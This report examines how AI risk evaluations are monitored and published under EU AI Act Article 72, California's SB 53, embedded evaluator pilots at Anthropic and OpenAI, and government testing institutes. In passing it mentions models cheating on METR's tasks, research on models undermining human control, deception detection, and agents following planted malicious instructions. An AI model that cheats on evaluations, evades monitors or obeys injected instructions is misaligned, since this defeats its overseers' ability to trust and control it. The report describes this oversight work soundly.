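Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement while the science is this young. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an evaluator could confirm or refute. An evaluator's verdict on such a question is partly opinion, so other experts need to see the evidence. The objection is much weaker for a measure like an impact ratio, because any competent auditor with the same data should get the same number.

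Confidential results also don't help buyers much. If a regulator privately finds two sepsis predictors acceptable, that won't help a hospital choose between them.

### Article 72 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-based medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it after sale. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of this data may come from the hospitals and employers that use the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the article.

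Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, but sets no tests, failure limits or schedule. One vendor might rerun a test set every month, while another might mostly collect complaints and argue that this was proportionate.

Under the EU AI Act, monitoring data goes mainly to the provider itself. The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which national authorities can inspect, along with the training and test data, when they need to. They must keep what they see confidential. Article 72 of the Act doesn't require providers to send authorities regular results or to publish any. The EU is setting up a public database of high-risk systems, but it will hold registration details rather than test scores.

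Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident. If a vendor found that its hiring software was unlawfully rejecting women, it would have to tell the authority, but the women might never find out. Under New York's law, an applicant could look for the impact ratio on the employer's website.

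When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the reports usually go to the European Commission's AI Office instead.

### The amended plan and the dates

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, with a list of what each plan had to contain. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 replaced that duty with one to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers still need a plan, but they will not have to use the template.

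Using guidance instead of a compulsory list will probably make plans harder to compare. With a compulsory list, an authority could have checked two vendors' plans item by item and noticed that only one included measuring errors by age group. Guidance may achieve much the same if most vendors follow it, though neither approach would have made the results public.

Published accounts seem to differ on when the duties begin. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of post-market monitoring and incident reporting, while Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives later dates for the high-risk requirements.

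| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general application date, which the amendments left unchanged |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

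The two accounts are compatible because Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which follows the Act's general start date, while the postponed requirements are in Chapter III. On this reading, the duty to monitor has formally applied since August 2026. But its purpose is to check compliance with Chapter III, so vendors of hiring software have little to check until December 2027. Even then, the Act will exempt most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A hospital or employer could therefore keep using an old system for years without the benefit of Article 72.

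### General-purpose models in the EU

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give businesses that build on a model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. The public is entitled to much less, mainly a summary of the training content. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

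Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This is closer to routine evaluation than anything in Article 72. But the updates go to the AI Office, and companies have to publish a summary only when doing so would help assess or reduce a systemic risk.

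### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and requires developers to publish more. They must publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

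A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is much better than silent omission, because readers know that something is missing and the state can later ask to see what was removed.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

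SB 53 therefore requires almost the opposite of routine publication. Companies must publish reports when they release models, but the reports they file regularly are confidential and cover models used inside the company. A change to a system prompt wouldn't normally require a new public report. Neither the sycophantic GPT-4o nor the three faults in Claude would have come close to the law's definition of a catastrophe.

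The public documents from 2026 partly describe process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is written for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and uses "systemic" risk to cover the dangers named in both. Its procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to some internal use where a model might get around human oversight. The results are in system cards, which SB 53 accepts as a way to publish the required information. SB 53 thus requires some of what large developers were already doing. Its main addition is the confidential summaries, whose quality outsiders can't judge.

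### How evaluators gained the right to publish

An outside evaluator may examine a company's private records but be unable to warn anyone about problems they find. Suppose a company commissions ten assessments and two reveal serious problems. If the company can veto publication, readers may see only the eight reassuring reports and not know that the other two exist.

Evaluators used to have weak protection against a developer choosing which of their findings to report. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, had tested its o3 model before release. It said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

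METR also published its own reports, but its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, as its GPT-5 report had. According to METR (2026), OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

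The same report shows why a one-line summary can mislead. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published both figures and said that neither was a robust measurement. A company that could publish only one of them could have strongly influenced readers' impressions by choosing which.

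### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers what it calls employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

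Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions.

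METR soon used its new freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

However, readers couldn't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is the situation Cotra worries about, since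 another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

Redaction isn't always this heavy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The October assessment concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, which is itself a commercial secret, so even narrow categories of redaction could cover most of the evidence.

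### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

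| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models and records chosen for each project |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement before a substantive talk with anyone not pre-approved |
| Limits on publication | No veto; redactions in agreed categories | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
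| Explaining the limits | METR can comment on redactions | Apollo and Transluce can say how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will get the unredacted report, including any findings withheld from the public.

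Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes this unusual rule from Apollo's terms. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff once switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo can't find the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but weakens one of the best ways of learning about undocumented problems.

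Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a related complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

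*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before assessors publish them. Like any delay in publishing results, this one should have a limit set in advance.

### Whether these evaluators are independent

Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

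METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that these ties don't determine its conclusions. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a damaging report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Ending it would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but that is a weaker protection than a law.

Funding is another problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sent.

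For routine evaluation, the narrow coverage of these arrangements is a bigger weakness than their limited independence. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and METR's October work at Anthropic concerned the speed of AI research. None of these projects would show whether ChatGPT's medical advice got worse after an update, or whether a chatbot serves Welsh speakers badly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is likewise about AI that might covertly work against its developers. Focusing on these topics is a good use of scarce access, since outsiders can test a public chatbot without working inside the company. But having embedded evaluators doesn't mean a company's products are routinely tested.

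### Government testers

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money, and they have sometimes published detailed results. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes released joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 the US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The US government had an interest in making a Chinese rival look bad, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders could try to repeat the tests.

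Access to American companies' unreleased models has mostly depended on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with both institutes. An institute that embarrassed a company could lose this access, though a government has more ways to pressure a company than a nonprofit does.

The US government has since become less open about its testing. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not release information about the framework. The need to keep effective attacks secret doesn't justify hiding the framework, because the government could say which risks it tests for and how many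 models it has examined without helping an attacker. Without that information, the public can't tell whether the testing is thorough or just a formality.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Independence from the developer | Power to publish | Coverage after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 72 | Low: providers monitor themselves, though authorities can inspect | No duty to publish results | Strong on paper, for high-risk systems |
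| SB 53 | Low: developers write the reports | Public reports are compulsory, with explained redactions | Weak: public reports follow releases |
| METR at Anthropic | Moderate: Anthropic controls access | Strong for conclusions, weaker for evidence | Little so far |
| OpenAI's assessors | Moderate: OpenAI controls access | Moderate: restrictions vary by assessor | Little so far |
| US and UK institutes' published evaluations | Fairly high, but access is often voluntary | Moderate: they have published detailed results | Occasional |
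| US testing framework of 2026 | Hard to judge | Unused: the government has withheld information | Access is for testing before release |

METR has the best publication rights of the outside evaluators, and Article 72 of the EU AI Act best covers systems in use, but no arrangement combines the two. A government could combine them by giving an outside evaluator the data that Article 72 requires providers to collect and a legal right to publish its conclusions. For hiring software, the evaluator could check each vendor's records every few months and publish separate results for each employer, identified only by a code letter. Applicants' data would stay private, and the vendor couldn't dismiss the evaluator after a bad result.
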